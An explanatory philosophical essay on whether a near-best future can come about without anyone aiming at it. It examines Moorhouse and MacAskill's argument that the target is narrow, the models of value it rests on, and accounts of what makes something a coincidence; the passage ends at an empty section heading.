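# Can a very good future come about without anyone aiming at it?

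## What does it mean for a good future to arise without anyone aiming at it?

Philosophers who study the long-run future of humanity disagree about what it would take for that future to go very well. People might have to work out what a very good future is and then bring it about. Or it might arise without anyone aiming at it, as a by-product of people earning a living, looking after their families, competing with rivals and pursuing whatever else they want. If it can arise this way, it might be enough for people now to avoid catastrophe and keep society running smoothly. Otherwise, somebody has to find out what is best and pursue it.

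The question in its current form comes from two essays by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill of the research organisation Forethought. *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) compares humanity to a ship's crew on an expedition to an uninhabited island, which stands for a future about as good as it could be. The crew might reach the island because it is large and close by, because they navigate well and steer for it, or because they send out small boats, so that only some of them need to get there. The companion essay, *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), explains the sailing terms. Good navigation means that most people with power come to hold the correct moral view and act on it. The small boats mean that only some people do, and that they bargain with everyone else. The essay then adds a case in which nobody on board cares about reaching the island.

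Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that only a narrow range of possible futures would be very good, so they think society is unlikely to reach one if nobody is aiming for it. If the range were wide, society could reach a very good future by accident. If it is narrow, something other than people's intentions would have to push society towards one.

### Measuring how good a future is

Moorhouse and MacAskill define "about as good as the future could be" in terms of probability. They rank all the ways the future might go from worst to best, weighting each by how likely a very well-informed observer would think it. A *best feasible future* is one at the 99.99th percentile of that ranking, which is roughly the best result in ten thousand draws. A *near-best future* has at least 90% of the value of a best feasible future, and a *mostly-great future* has at least 50%. The ranking includes futures in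 which people try very hard to do what is best, so a future that nobody aimed at is judged against futures that somebody did aim at.

*No Easy Eutopia* also calls a near-best future a "eutopia". Thomas More coined "utopia" in 1516 from Greek words meaning "no place", and the paper replaces "no" with the Greek root for "good" to suggest something excellent but attainable.

Percentages of value make sense only on a scale, and the scale here comes from gambles. Set extinction at 0 and a best feasible future at 1. To place some other future F between them, compare a guarantee of F with a gamble that yields a best feasible future with probability *p* and extinction otherwise. Then adjust *p* until the guarantee and the gamble are equally good. The value of F is that *p*:

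A future F has value *v*(F) = *p* if getting F for certain is exactly as good as a gamble with a chance *p* of the best future and a chance 1 − *p* of extinction.

A future is worth half as much as the best one if it is exactly as good as a 50–50 gamble between the best future and extinction. This is the standard method from expected utility theory, except that it ranks futures by how good they are overall rather than by one person's preferences.

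This makes "mostly great" a more demanding label than it sounds. If a future of peace, health and plenty for everyone has a value of 0.4, then a coin toss between the best feasible future and the end of humanity is better than having that peaceful future for certain. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that this is far from obvious. In a note to *No Easy Eutopia*, they add that a person can think the gamble better and still think it wrong to take, because it runs an enormous risk on other people's behalf. The 50% line isn't special, since a rise from 10% to 20% of the best feasible future's value is worth exactly as much as a rise from 45% to 55%.

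Some moral views don't fit the scale. A person may think that some pairs of futures can't be ranked, even as equal, or may reject the idea of goodness from an impartial point of view. Moorhouse and MacAskill leave such views out without calling them unreasonable, and *Convergence and Compromise* concedes that most people today probably don't rank futures precisely enough to put numbers on them. This limits the argument, because anyone who rejects the scale can still ask whether a wonderful future could arise without anyone aiming at it, but not whether that future would reach 90% on the scale.

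### Aiming at the good and aiming at a particular good

Many people do good without aiming at the good in the sense that matters here. Moorhouse and MacAskill use the example of Alice, who helps the poor. Suppose she learned that something else would be better. If she would keep helping the poor anyway, because that is what she wants to do, she is aiming at a particular good. If she would switch, she is aiming at the good, meaning whatever turns out to be best. On an ordinary day, both motives would lead her to act the same way. Her behavior would differ once she learned of a better option, and perhaps earlier, since she has much reason to look for one only if she wants what is best.

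Philosophers distinguish aiming at a particular good (*de re*) from aiming at the good, whatever it is (*de dicto*). *Convergence and Compromise* gives the example of Bob, who asks to speak to the manager. If he asks because the manager is his friend, he wants a particular person, but if he has a complaint, he wants whoever the manager is and may have to find out who that is.

Wanting what is best does not guarantee achieving it. Carbonell (2013), in *De Dicto Desires and Morality as Fetish*, points out that a person can have a standing desire to do whatever is right while having no idea what is right. If her idea of what is right is dreadful, she will want to do something dreadful. The philosopher Michael Smith criticized the desire itself in 1994, calling it a fetish. On his account, good people care directly about honesty, their children and other people's well-being, and someone who cares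 about these things only because they are right has missed the point of morality. Carbonell replies that the two kinds of motive can work together, with the general desire to do right keeping a check on the particular ones. Bosco (2025), in *Is De Dicto motivation manifestly a no-go?*, also challenges Smith's charge.

That dispute is about what makes a person admirable, though, and a motive that is unattractive in a friend could still be indispensable in a crew. Moorhouse and MacAskill make more or less this reply. If the island is small, reaching it may require some people with exactly the motive Smith disliked.

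Howard (2021) describes a stranger possibility in *Moral Fetishism and a Third Desire for What's Right*. Suppose, for illustration, that the right act is always the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jules performs such an act, feels a warm tingle, and from then on wants to do more acts of that kind. He never thinks of them as right, but he is attracted to the very feature that makes them right. By the test that separates the two Alices, Jules presumably isn't aiming at the good, because learning that something other than pleasure mattered would leave him unmoved. A world run by people like Jules could reach the island, and that would count as an unaimed success. It would be rather puzzling, though, how everyone came to be attracted to exactly the right thing.

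"Without anyone aiming" can be read strictly or loosely. On the strict reading, nobody is trying to bring about what is best. When Moorhouse and MacAskill ask how small the island is, they use a looser condition: people make no more serious an effort to promote the very best outcomes than they do today. Some people do make that effort today, so a very good future that meets only the loose condition might depend heavily on them, and it would be weak evidence that nobody needs to aim.

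### Three hard cases

In doubtful cases the thing to ask is whether anybody, at any stage, chose as they did because the result would be best.

One way an indifferent crew might reach the right island, according to Moorhouse and MacAskill, is that the sailors work only for pay and get it only if they do their jobs. They resemble Kant's shopkeeper, discussed by Howard, who treats his customers honestly only because his shop depends on a reputation for honesty. Neither the sailors nor the shopkeeper is aiming at the good. But somebody drew up the sailors' contract, and if the ship's owner picked that island because it was the best place to go, the owner was aiming at the good. The voyage counts as unaimed only if the sailors' pay depended on following the right course without anyone having arranged this because the course was right.

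Suppose a founder wants whatever is best for the distant future, doesn't know what that is, and writes a constitution under which better arguments tend to win. Two centuries later, nobody remembers why the rules exist. Officials follow them out of habit or to get promoted, and the society ends up close to the best feasible future. Nobody alive is aiming at that future, but it came about because the founder was, so it didn't arise without anyone aiming at it. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), in which MacAskill discusses what should come after superintelligent AI, proposes a similar approach. It advises against drawing up an ideal society and recommends a stable intermediate state that is on track for a near-best future, "whatever that might look like". People who built such a state would be aiming at the good, even if their successors only maintained it. But if the founder had wanted something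 particular, such as a pious colony or a rich one, and the rules happened to lead to something far better, that future would have arisen without anyone aiming at it.

The remaining case is a person who foresees a good result but doesn't seek it. Joshua Knobe's *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language* (2003) describes a company chairman who starts a new programme solely because it will make money. He knows that it will also affect the environment and doesn't care at all. Among people told that the effect was harmful, 82% said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23% of those told that it was beneficial said that he helped it intentionally. "Intentionally" doesn't mean quite the same as "aiming", but for good effects most people's judgement agrees with the test used on Alice, since the chairman would go ahead even if he were told that his programme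 would do nothing for the environment. A society could likewise foresee a near-best future, not care about it, and reach it without aiming at it.

### Better than today, or nearly the best?

Whether a future *better than today's world* can arise without anyone aiming at it is a different question from whether a *near-best* future can. The two are easy to confuse because evidence of unplanned progress seems to bear on both.

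A future could be far better than the present and still fall far short of mostly great. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a future in which the world stays as it is now has a value of 0.00001, on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best future is 1. A future a thousand times better would have a value of 0.01. Its people would have good reason to be delighted, but it would have only a fiftieth of the value that a mostly-great future requires. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that a world driven by self-interest could become "staggeringly better" than the present one, but they doubt that it would come near the best. In *Viatopia*, MacAskill likewise sees little reason to think that market and geopolitical forces, left to themselves, would produce a result close to the best possible.

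The fractions can also mislead by making a future sound worse than it would be. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, an online question-and-answer session, Moorhouse worried that a future with a tiny fraction of the best possible value sounds barren or hollow, though it need not be. The joy, freedom and discovery in it would be real, and could far exceed all the good that people have enjoyed so far.

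A reader in the same thread instead compared society to a ship already drifting through a sea with better and worse regions, and suggested improving the ship so that it moves reliably towards better water. The reader agreed that the best futures occupy a very narrow region and that a drifting ship would probably never find it. But by Moorhouse and MacAskill's own account, crews who steer for the island will probably miss it too, so the reader questioned organising everything around it. This advice deserves an answer, but it gives no reason to think that a near-best future can arise without anyone aiming at it, and the reader didn't suggest that it did.

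### Christiano's two pictures

The researcher Paul Christiano discussed this issue in February 2013 in *Why might the future be good?*, a post on his blog, Rational Altruist. He had noticed people telling two quite different stories about how a good future might come about. In the bargaining story, decision-makers have morally valuable lives and want the best for themselves, and they create a world that is good to live in by bargaining with one another. In the altruists' story, some people in the future care about roughly what Christiano cares about and use their influence to make the world good.

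He thought people's priorities should depend on which story they believe. Those who believe the bargaining story should want governments to be effective, markets to be efficient, and people to know what really makes them happy, while those who believe the altruists' story should care more about what future people will value and whether altruists have the means to succeed.

Christiano concluded that the goodness of a world comes mostly from explicit effort to make it good, and he suspected that this holds even when only a small minority makes the effort. One reason was that self-interested people may build a good world for themselves but have little reason to create as many new people as they could, and he regarded large populations as a huge source of value. He also doubted that self-interest would give later generations minds that enjoy being alive. Nearly all resources might go to automation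 that experiences nothing, or to minds that crave survival and feel no joy, and such beings would not make themselves happier simply by following their own interests. Unless people coordinated to prevent this, it could be ruled out only if a law of nature made productive people happy, which Christiano found implausible. He was still fairly hopeful about the future because he expected patient altruists to gain influence over time.

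His altruists differ somewhat from the navigators in the island picture, because they share his values and so might be devoted to a particular good and unwilling to change course. He was also asking where most of a world's value comes from, not whether that world is near-best, but his conclusion still bears on the island picture. If explicit effort creates most of the value, then a world in which nobody makes that effort misses out on most of the value it could have had, and would seem to fall short of even a mostly-great future.

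Christiano's argument depends on how much more good altruists do with their resources, and he described his answer to that question as "mostly vague hand-waving". It also depends on his view that a world with twice as many happy people is twice as good. Someone who thinks value levels off once enough people are flourishing could accept everything he says about self-interest and still believe that the bargainers would end up with most of what is worth having.

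## How narrow is the target?

*No Easy Eutopia*, a Forethought essay on how narrow the target is, describes a future it calls *common-sense utopia*. In it, a hundred billion people are all wonderfully happy. They live on Earth or beyond it, as they choose, and may do almost anything that doesn't harm others. They have stopped fighting wars and settle disputes by bargaining. Their science advances without endangering anyone, and they have turned the Earth back into a natural paradise where hardly any animal or artificial mind suffers. Some people think a great future requires little more than abundance and freedom, a view the essay calls easygoing liberalism. They will say that common-sense utopia is at least mostly great. If they are right, and if growing wealth and knowledge tend to lead somewhere like it, nobody has to aim at anything more specific.

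MacAskill and finm (2025), in *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a forum summary of the essay (finm is Moorhouse's username), compare a guaranteed common-sense utopia with a gamble that has a 10% chance of a truly best future and a 90% chance of extinction within a few hundred years. They admit that intuition strongly favours the guaranteed utopia, which would put its value above 0.1. But they think this intuition is wrong, partly because a happy society could make enormous mistakes without noticing.

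### Errors that happy people might miss

Nobody in common-sense utopia suffers because the population isn't larger. But on the *total view* in population ethics, the value of a population is the sum of everyone's wellbeing, so a galaxy of flourishing lives could be worth billions of times as much as a single solar system of them. If the hundred billion people in this utopia never expanded, they would miss out on nearly all of that value. On a *critical-level view*, a life adds value only to the extent that its wellbeing exceeds some positive threshold. Expansion could then be a mistake, because a vast number of happy but very short lives might fall below the threshold and make the future worse than extinction.

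Digital minds raise a similar problem. If people own them as they now own software, these minds might have far worse lives than they could have had, or die in huge numbers when people switch them off. If they instead get full voting rights, they could multiply much faster than humans and soon hold most of the votes. On moral views that give special importance to human values, almost everything worthwhile might then disappear.

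Theories of wellbeing mostly have the same practical implications today, since money, health and education help people on any of them. Their implications would differ in a civilisation that could design new kinds of minds. If only conscious experience matters, the best use of resources might be machines in a state of permanent bliss, and a world of friendship, striving and art would waste most of its resources. But if friendship and achievement matter in themselves, it would be wasteful to build those machines instead. Space raises a similar conflict, because some environmentalists would want the stars left as a permanent nature reserve, while other people see a barren planet as a missed chance to create good lives.

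Getting even a dull-sounding parameter wrong could be ruinous. Suppose a society wrongly counts each year as 2% less important than the year before. It would accept a benefit next year even if that caused a loss half as large every year for a million years, starting two centuries from now.

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that often no choice is safe on most reasonable moral views, without saying which answers are right. They also observe that severe, unnoticed moral error has been normal in history. Many people think it still is: a cosmopolitan sees millions of children dying of preventable diseases, an opponent of abortion sees more than 70 million abortions a year, and a socialist sees extreme inequality.

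These examples show that moral views disagree about what would ruin a future, but not that any one view is hard to satisfy. An easygoing liberal can find several of them untroubling. She can also accept that today's world is dreadful and still think a great one is close. A note in MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, the collected edition of the essays, compares her position to that of a person whose life is satisfying apart from chronic pain. Once doctors find a cure, that person can have a nearly ideal life.

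### The definition of a narrow target

*No Easy Eutopia* defines the target's narrowness by how likely people are to hit it. It uses a reasonable probability distribution over the ways the future could go, assuming that humanity survives and that people who try to promote the very best outcomes, whatever those are, exert no more serious pressure than they do today. A moral view is *fussy*, and the target narrow, to the extent that mostly-great futures are very unlikely on that distribution. The essay suggests a probability below 1% as a rough threshold. The more likely mostly-great futures are, the more *easygoing* the view and the broader the target.

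So the target's width depends on probability, not on how many kinds of future are good. If only one kind of society were mostly great, but trade and technology led there from almost everywhere, the target would be broad by this definition. Ethics alone therefore can't establish that the target is narrow. That also requires a view about where ordinary motives and pressures lead, and that view affects how much the coincidence objection can prove. Yet most of the essay's arguments are about ethics. They show how specific a mostly-great future has to be, but the reader has to assume that nothing in the ordinary course of events favours it.

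### Multiplying the factors

One flaw can ruin an otherwise excellent future if the future's value is a product of several factors. Total utilitarianism works roughly like this. It values a population at its size times its average wellbeing, so even a cosmically large population of the wrong kind of being is worth almost nothing. The collected edition gives an example in which six factors score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average is 0.78, but their product is only 0.02.

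The essay turns this into a toy model. The value of the future is

*V* = *X*₁ × *X*₂ × … × *X*ₙ

where each of the *N* factors is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the rest. Each factor has a mean of ½. Since they are independent, the mean of the product is the product of the means, or 2⁻ᴺ. With five factors this is 1/32, or about 0.03, although the average score across the factors is still 0.5. The distribution is also very lopsided. The median future has a value of about 0.009, a future at the 75th percentile has 0.034, and only about 0.08% of futures exceed 0.5.

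A mostly-great future has at least half the value of a best feasible future, not half the model's maximum, so that last figure isn't the share of mostly-great futures. The essay is inconsistent about what counts as a best feasible future. Its toy model uses the 99.9th percentile, which has a value of about 0.48, while its formal definition uses the 99.99th, which has a value of about 0.64. Under the formal definition, a mostly-great future needs a value of at least 0.32, and about 0.6% of futures reach that. With the 99.9th percentile, the threshold is 0.24 and the share is about 1.6%, which is above the essay's rough 1% mark. With five factors, then, whether the share falls below that mark depends on a choice of percentile that has nothing to do with ethics.

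The number of factors makes more difference. Using the 99.99th percentile throughout, the model gives these results:

| Number of factors | Mean value | Value of a best feasible future | Share of futures that are mostly great |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.99 | 16% |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.92 | 4% |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.79 | 1.5% |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.64 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.11 | 0.08% |

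With five factors, a future that scores 0.8 on each only just counts as mostly great, since 0.8⁵ is about 0.33. A future that is perfect on four and scores 0.3 on the fifth doesn't count.

All this depends on multiplying the factors together. If the value of the future were the *average* of the same five independent factors, about 62% of futures would be mostly great, compared with 0.6% under multiplication. Moorhouse and MacAskill defend multiplication with analogies. Personal wealth seems to follow roughly the distribution that a product of many factors would produce, and the life of someone who has severe depression but otherwise has everything may be closer to an average life than to the best lives. The depression case is persuasive, but depression spoils nearly everything else in a life, and it isn't clear that a lack of variety would do the same to a civilisation. The essay suggests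 that a future of happy, free clones could fall far short of ideal. But someone who thinks the lack of variety would remove only a tenth or a quarter of that future's value has no reason to multiply by a number near zero.

The model also assumes that each factor is as likely to score 0.1 as 0.9. This uniform distribution assumes we know nothing about where society is heading, but we might learn something about that from history. If ordinary pressures kept every factor between 0.8 and 1, more than nine in ten futures would be mostly great, even though the factors are multiplied together.

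The factors also need not be independent, since whatever gets one of them right might get the others right too. Carl Shulman, a researcher commenting on the summary by MacAskill and finm, argued that if value is "hyper-fragile", fixing one factor achieves little because society will still get many others wrong. It might raise the future's value from a ten-billionth of the optimum to a billionth. He thought far more value lay in worlds where better reasoning, better bargaining and greater wealth lead society to get things right systematically. MacAskill replied that this argument holds for a hundred factors but perhaps not for five. They were discussing where to direct effort, but the independence assumption fails in the worlds where Shulman thought most of the value lay.

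One defect of the model is that it makes the future look too good, because a product of numbers between 0 and 1 can't be negative and so no future in the model is worse than extinction. A questioner in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* of April 2026 objected that the series assumes a net-positive future, even though people's descendants may become so different that we should expect a neutral future. Moorhouse answered that he and MacAskill had left out negative futures to keep the argument focused, and that they didn't think such futures very unlikely. Including negative futures would lower the average value of the future, and would make mostly-great futures rarer if they replaced some of the good ones.

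### Value in proportion to resources

The essay's more systematic argument, which doesn't depend on the toy model, sorts moral views by how the greatest achievable value grows with the resources a civilisation controls. On a *linear* view, twice the resources allow twice the value. Total utilitarianism is the standard example, at least on large scales, because each parcel of matter and energy adds to the total separately, however much good there is elsewhere.

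On such views size matters enormously. Humanity could in principle affect about 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal society that filled the Milky Way and went no further would achieve only one 20-billionth of what was possible. Quality matters just as much. Roughly,

value = (share of resources used) × (average efficiency of use, relative to the best use).

The essay concludes that nearly all resources must go to very nearly the best use. That is a little too strong for a mostly-great future, since half the resources would be enough if all of that half went to the best use. But the margin is small. A civilisation that uses 70% of the resources at 70% of the best possible efficiency achieves 49% of the best possible value, just short of half.

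How hard this is depends on how much better the best use is than the uses people would ordinarily choose. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect a *fat-tailed* distribution, in which a few uses are far better than nearly all the rest. They point to health programmes, the prices and benefits of consumer goods, and extreme experiences. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In a survey they cite, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

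The numbers people put on their own ecstasies are weak evidence, and the essay itself treats Russell's remark as hyperbole. The argument has better support in the astronomical range of options open to a civilisation that could design minds from scratch. The best option might be a planet that lasts for aeons or a moment of bliss in a computer the size of a sugar cube. It would be surprising if what people built for their own reasons came within a factor of two of the best, and a future only half as good as the best would miss the target even if it used every galaxy.

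The collected edition raises an objection to calling utilitarianism linear in practice. Utilitarians might care most about a small chance of creating infinite value, or about bargains with distant civilisations they can never contact. They would try the most promising options first, so additional resources would matter less and less. MacAskill answers that a civilisation would still have to devote itself to something very specific and unusual, so the target would stay narrow.

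Another response is to reject the linear scale. On a linear view, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is vastly better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia, which occupies only one solar system out of about 10²² stars. If a future can be wonderful with a tiny fraction of the best future's value, as Moorhouse stressed, then perhaps a linear scale is a poor measure of a hundred billion wonderful lives, since they barely register on it.

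### Value with a ceiling

People who distrust the linear scale usually say that value is *bounded*, meaning that no possible world can exceed a certain level of value. Past some point, more of the same good things adds less and less. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that bounded value rarely leads to an easygoing view, though it may seem to.

If the ceiling applies to the whole universe, the view is again linear for practical purposes. The universe is probably far larger than the part anyone can observe, and it very likely contains a great many other civilisations. Human actions therefore change total value by only a tiny amount, and a tiny stretch of a smooth curve is almost a straight line.

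To avoid this, the ceiling has to apply to the *difference* that humanity makes. It also has to be low, so that a civilisation can get near it with modest resources. Then everything depends on how the view combines good things with bad ones. It might count them separately, measuring all the good on one curve that flattens out and all the bad on another, and then adding the two results. Or it might count them jointly, subtracting the bad from the good before applying the curve. Writing *g* for the amount of good, *b* for the amount of bad and *f* for the curve:

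separate counting: *v* = *f*(*g*) + *f*(−*b*)

joint counting: *v* = *f*(*g* − *b*)

Separate counting seems more natural to Moorhouse and MacAskill, but it means that a tiny share of bad can cancel half the value of an otherwise very good future. Suppose that common-sense utopia, in its one solar system, gets at least halfway to the ceiling, and that the view treats good and bad symmetrically. Now suppose that a civilisation fills all 10²² stars that humanity can affect, and that one part in 10²² of what it does is bad. That is one star system's worth of bad, so by symmetry it gets at least halfway to the floor. The good is worth almost 1 and the bad is worth −0.5 or less, so the total is at most about 0.5. For comparison, one part in 10²² of the world's present wealth, which the collected edition puts at $400 trillion, is about four millionths of a cent.

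The target is narrow here because a mostly-great future must contain practically nothing bad. If bad things weigh more than good ones, as many people believe, even less will spoil it. With a higher ceiling, it would take more bad to spoil the future, but if the ceiling is high enough, the view becomes linear in practice, and common-sense utopia no longer counts as mostly great.

In the discussion thread, Moorhouse described a related position he thought coherent. A person may be satisfied if her own corner of the universe is as she wants it and the rest contains nothing she finds morally repugnant. He called such views "not totally doomed", though the series gives reasons to think they are less tenable than they seem. Such a person needs very little for herself, but her satisfaction still depends on what everyone else does across the rest of the universe.

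### The easygoing view and what it costs

Counting goods and bads together, with a low ceiling on the value of the difference humanity makes, does produce an easygoing view. In the same civilisation of 10²² stars, one bad star system would not noticeably change the future's value. Even if 40% of everything were bad, the surplus of good over bad would be enormous, and the future's value would be just below the ceiling.

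That result is hard to accept, and a variant of it is even harder. Suppose a future contains a million galaxies of bad things and just enough galaxies of good things to cancel them, so that the whole is exactly as good as extinction. On this view, adding one common-sense utopia around one star would make that future mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this *scale-tipping* and find it very implausible that such a small addition could matter so much.

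Judging options only by the difference humanity makes has a second problem. It can mean ranking one option above another even when the lower-ranked option gives the universe at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some levels. This violates *stochastic dominance*, one of the least controversial principles for choosing under uncertainty.

The view may also favour human extinction. Good futures have a ceiling, but bad ones seem to have no floor, because a terrible world could always be made worse by making it bigger. In an example from the essay, the best feasible future has a value of 1 and the worst has −10,000. A gamble between them is then worse than extinction if the chance of the worst future exceeds about one in 10,000. A floor would prevent this, but someone near the floor could then accept almost unlimited additional suffering for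 a small chance of improvement.

A commenter on the summary, OscarD, proposed a way to avoid scale-tipping. His view multiplies average wellbeing by a function of population size that levels off, but lets bad worlds keep getting worse in proportion to their size. One more happy galaxy among countless others then changes neither the average nor the total by much. MacAskill agreed that this avoids the problem and said the philosopher Yew-Kwang Ng had originally proposed a similar view. But it too has to be applied only to the difference humanity makes, or it becomes linear in practice, and it probably favours early extinction. It also makes the value of what happens in one place depend on how many people live elsewhere. OscarD accepted these as important weaknesses and said he leaned towards the total view anyway.

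These problems don't settle the question in the essay's favour, because linear views have a serious problem of their own, the 0.001% gamble. Every view implies something that most people find absurd, so rejecting the easygoing view requires judging which absurdity is worse. Moorhouse and MacAskill make that judgement openly and conclude only that easygoingness is unlikely.

### Not knowing which view is right

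Someone who can't decide among these views might try averaging them. The essay's example is a person who divides her confidence equally among a linear view, a view with both a ceiling and a floor, and a view with only a ceiling. Common-sense utopia has a value of 0.0001 on the linear view and 0.8 on each of the other two. The average is 0.53, which would make common-sense utopia mostly great.

Moorhouse and MacAskill reject this average because it assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on every view. The size of that gap depends on the size of the universe. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part humanity can affect was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Anyone using this method would have had to respond to the discovery by cutting the linear view's weight to less than a billionth of what it had been, which seems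 absurd. The methods they find more plausible give the linear view higher stakes, which makes the combined ranking fussy. A possible reply appears in MacAskill's collected edition. Before knowing what the universe is like, a supporter of the linear view would want most of her influence in worlds where people could create far more value than in this one, so she should have very little influence here. Moorhouse and MacAskill call such comparisons "very thorny" and draw no strong conclusion from them.

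Those methods settle how much weight each view should have in a decision, but they don't change the probability that an easygoing view is correct. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) makes the related point that an overall estimate of humanity's chances may combine some credence that flourishing is almost impossible with some that it is very easy. Someone who gives an easygoing view a one-in-five chance of being right should give the same chance to the target being broad. If it is broad, reaching it without aiming would need no special explanation.

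## Why would reaching it unaimed be a coincidence?

Suppose the easygoing views are wrong, and only a few of the ways things might go are mostly great. Could society still end up with one of them if nobody were aiming at the good? Moorhouse and MacAskill take up this question near the end of *Convergence and Compromise*, and their main reason for doubt is short. Hitting a narrow target without trying would seem to be "an extraordinary coincidence", so anyone who expects it to happen has to explain why it wouldn't be one. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

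1. Mostly-great futures are a small share of the feasible ones.
2. Nobody aims at the good.
3. If nothing connects what drives events with what is good, the chance of a mostly-great future is about as small as that share.
4. No connection is strong enough to make the chance much larger.

So a mostly-great future is unlikely.

Premise 2 is a supposition, since some people do aim at the good. It matters because aiming is the most obvious way to connect what drives events with what is good. If powerful people want whatever is best and can work out what that is, good outcomes happen partly because they are good. Without such people, something else has to provide the connection. Moorhouse and MacAskill support premise 4 by considering candidates such as self-interest and judging each too weak, but they may have missed some.

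### What makes something a coincidence

The philosopher Harjit Bhogal, in *Coincidences and the Grain of Explanation* (2020), recalls sitting next to the same stranger on his flights to and from Denver. This has the two features that philosophers usually look for in a coincidence. There is a striking match, and nothing of the right kind connects the things that match. If he had sat next to two different strangers, there would have been no match to notice. If the person beside him had been his partner, travelling with him, the match would not have been a coincidence.

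It is hard to say what kind of connection is missing when something is a coincidence. It can't be a common cause, because almost any two events have the Big Bang as a common cause. It can't be one event causing the other either, as an example Bhogal borrows from the philosopher Tamar Lando shows. A boy in a courtyard throws a ball too high, and it bounces off a piano on one balcony and onto a piano on another, hitting the high A on both. The first bounce caused the second, but it is still a coincidence that the two notes were the same.

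Bhogal's solution is to separate explaining why each event happened as it did from explaining why the events match. In a coincidence, the best available explanation of the match just repeats the explanation of the separate events. The ball's exact path explains why it struck each key, and there is nothing to add about why the two notes were the same. For a couple on a trip there is something to add, because they would have sat together on whatever flights they took. De Rizzo (2021), in *Explaining coincidences*, rejects both Lando's account and Bhogal's and defends a third, but he too thinks the difference between coincidences and other matches lies in how the explanation works. The argument about the future doesn't depend on which of them is right.

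To scientists, a large coincidence counts against a theory. *What's the Coincidence in Debunking?* (Bhogal, 2023) gives an example from cosmology. Faint radiation left over from the early universe fills all of space, and its temperature is almost exactly the same everywhere, at 2.725 degrees above absolute zero. Things in contact tend to reach the same temperature, but according to the older version of the Big Bang theory, some regions of space are so far apart that nothing, not even light, could have passed between them. The older theory can account for each region's temperature by assuming that the universe began in just the right state, but it can account for the match only by giving that explanation separately for each region. Physicists took this as a powerful reason to reject the theory in favour of one in which the early universe expanded extremely fast, so that regions now far apart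 had once been in contact.

Bhogal writes in *On Unexplained (Modal) Patterns* that some patterns call out for explanation, which gives us a reason, though not a decisive one, to reject theories that fail to explain them. In simple cases, the reason is just probability. A fair coin has about one chance in 1.1 trillion of landing heads 40 times in a row. Someone who thought there was a one-in-a-million chance that a coin had two heads should, after seeing it do this, think it about a million times more likely to be two-headed than fair.

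### A match that nobody has observed

The observer began to wonder about the coin after it had landed, and physicists inferred a connection from a match they found after measuring the radiation. Nobody has observed a near-best future, so there is no match yet to explain. Moorhouse and MacAskill instead start from the lack of a connection and expect that there will be no match. If historians one day lived in a near-best world that nobody had aimed at, they would have excellent grounds for thinking that something had connected ordinary motives with the good, even before they knew what it was. People today don't have that evidence.

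This makes the demand for an explanation weaker than it sounds. Someone who claims that the match *will* happen needs an explanation, but to put a probability on it they need to judge only how likely it is that a good enough explanation exists, whether or not anyone has found it.

It also means that a coincidence need not be unlikely. Bhogal imagines two people who each toss a fair coin at home once a day and always get the same result. If the laws of nature are deterministic, the state of the early universe guaranteed this, but it is still a coincidence. In the same way, what people ordinarily want might, by pure fluke, be bound to lead to the best feasible future, and that would still be a coincidence. We shouldn't expect it, because nobody has grounds for believing in that fluke over the countless alternatives in which the same motives lead somewhere worse.

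Philosophers argue over a similar match in metaethics, the study of what morality is. Natural selection favoured moral beliefs that helped people leave descendants. If moral truths don't depend on what anyone thinks, as robust realists hold, it looks like luck if those beliefs are true. Sharon Street and others treat this as a reason to doubt realism. David Enoch and other realists reply that survival explains both the beliefs and the moral truths. For example, parents believe they should feed their children because children whose parents believed this survived, and feeding them is good because it helps them survive. Bhogal thinks the coincidence remains, since this reply explains particular beliefs and particular truths but not why they match. But a link like Enoch's could be enough for a forecaster. If survival is good and selection favours whatever survives, there is reason to expect more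 of that good in future, even if philosophers would still call the match a coincidence. The forecaster's worry would be whether survival makes up enough of what is good.

### Counting futures

Premise 3 turns a share of futures into a chance, so it depends on how we measure that share. Even if we count every possible future equally, the share depends on how we describe the futures. Suppose they differ only in how far civilisation spreads from Earth, up to some greatest distance, and that value is proportional to the volume of space it fills. To reach at least half the greatest value, civilisation must spread at least 79% of the greatest distance. About 21% of futures manage this if we count every distance equally, but 50% do if we count every volume equally. The futures and their values are the same in both cases, and it is hard to see what would make one way of counting the right one.

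Even with an agreed way of counting, the chance of reaching a very good future may be very different from the share of possible futures that are very good. A drifting ship doesn't visit every part of the sea equally often. A current might carry every unsteered ship to the same stretch of coast. Nobody arranged the current with the island in mind, but its direction could determine whether nearly every ship arrives there or hardly any do. A passenger who knows nothing about currents might reasonably put her chance of arriving at the island's share of the sea, but she should drop that estimate as soon as she learns which way the water is moving. People already know something about where trade, rivalry and family life tend to lead, so premise 3 gives them at most a starting point, to be corrected by whatever else they know.

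Moorhouse and MacAskill weight futures by likelihood instead. The well-informed observer's probabilities define a best feasible future. In a note to the collected edition, MacAskill calls these probabilities "pseudo-objective" because even that observer can't foresee the results of chaotic processes, in which tiny differences have large effects. He avoids using the reader's own probabilities because a reader could then never change her mind about how good the best feasible future is. He also wants the standard to stay fixed. Otherwise, anything that improved every possible future would raise the standard too, and we would get no closer to meeting it.

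This avoids the trouble with distances and volumes, but it makes premise 3 trivial if the weights assume that nobody is aiming. The share of mostly-great futures is then the same thing as the chance of reaching one without aiming. An observer that well informed would presumably know whether self-interest or competition tends to produce good results, and would already have allowed for that in the weights, so pointing out such a connection afterwards could not raise the chance.

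### Two meanings of "narrow"

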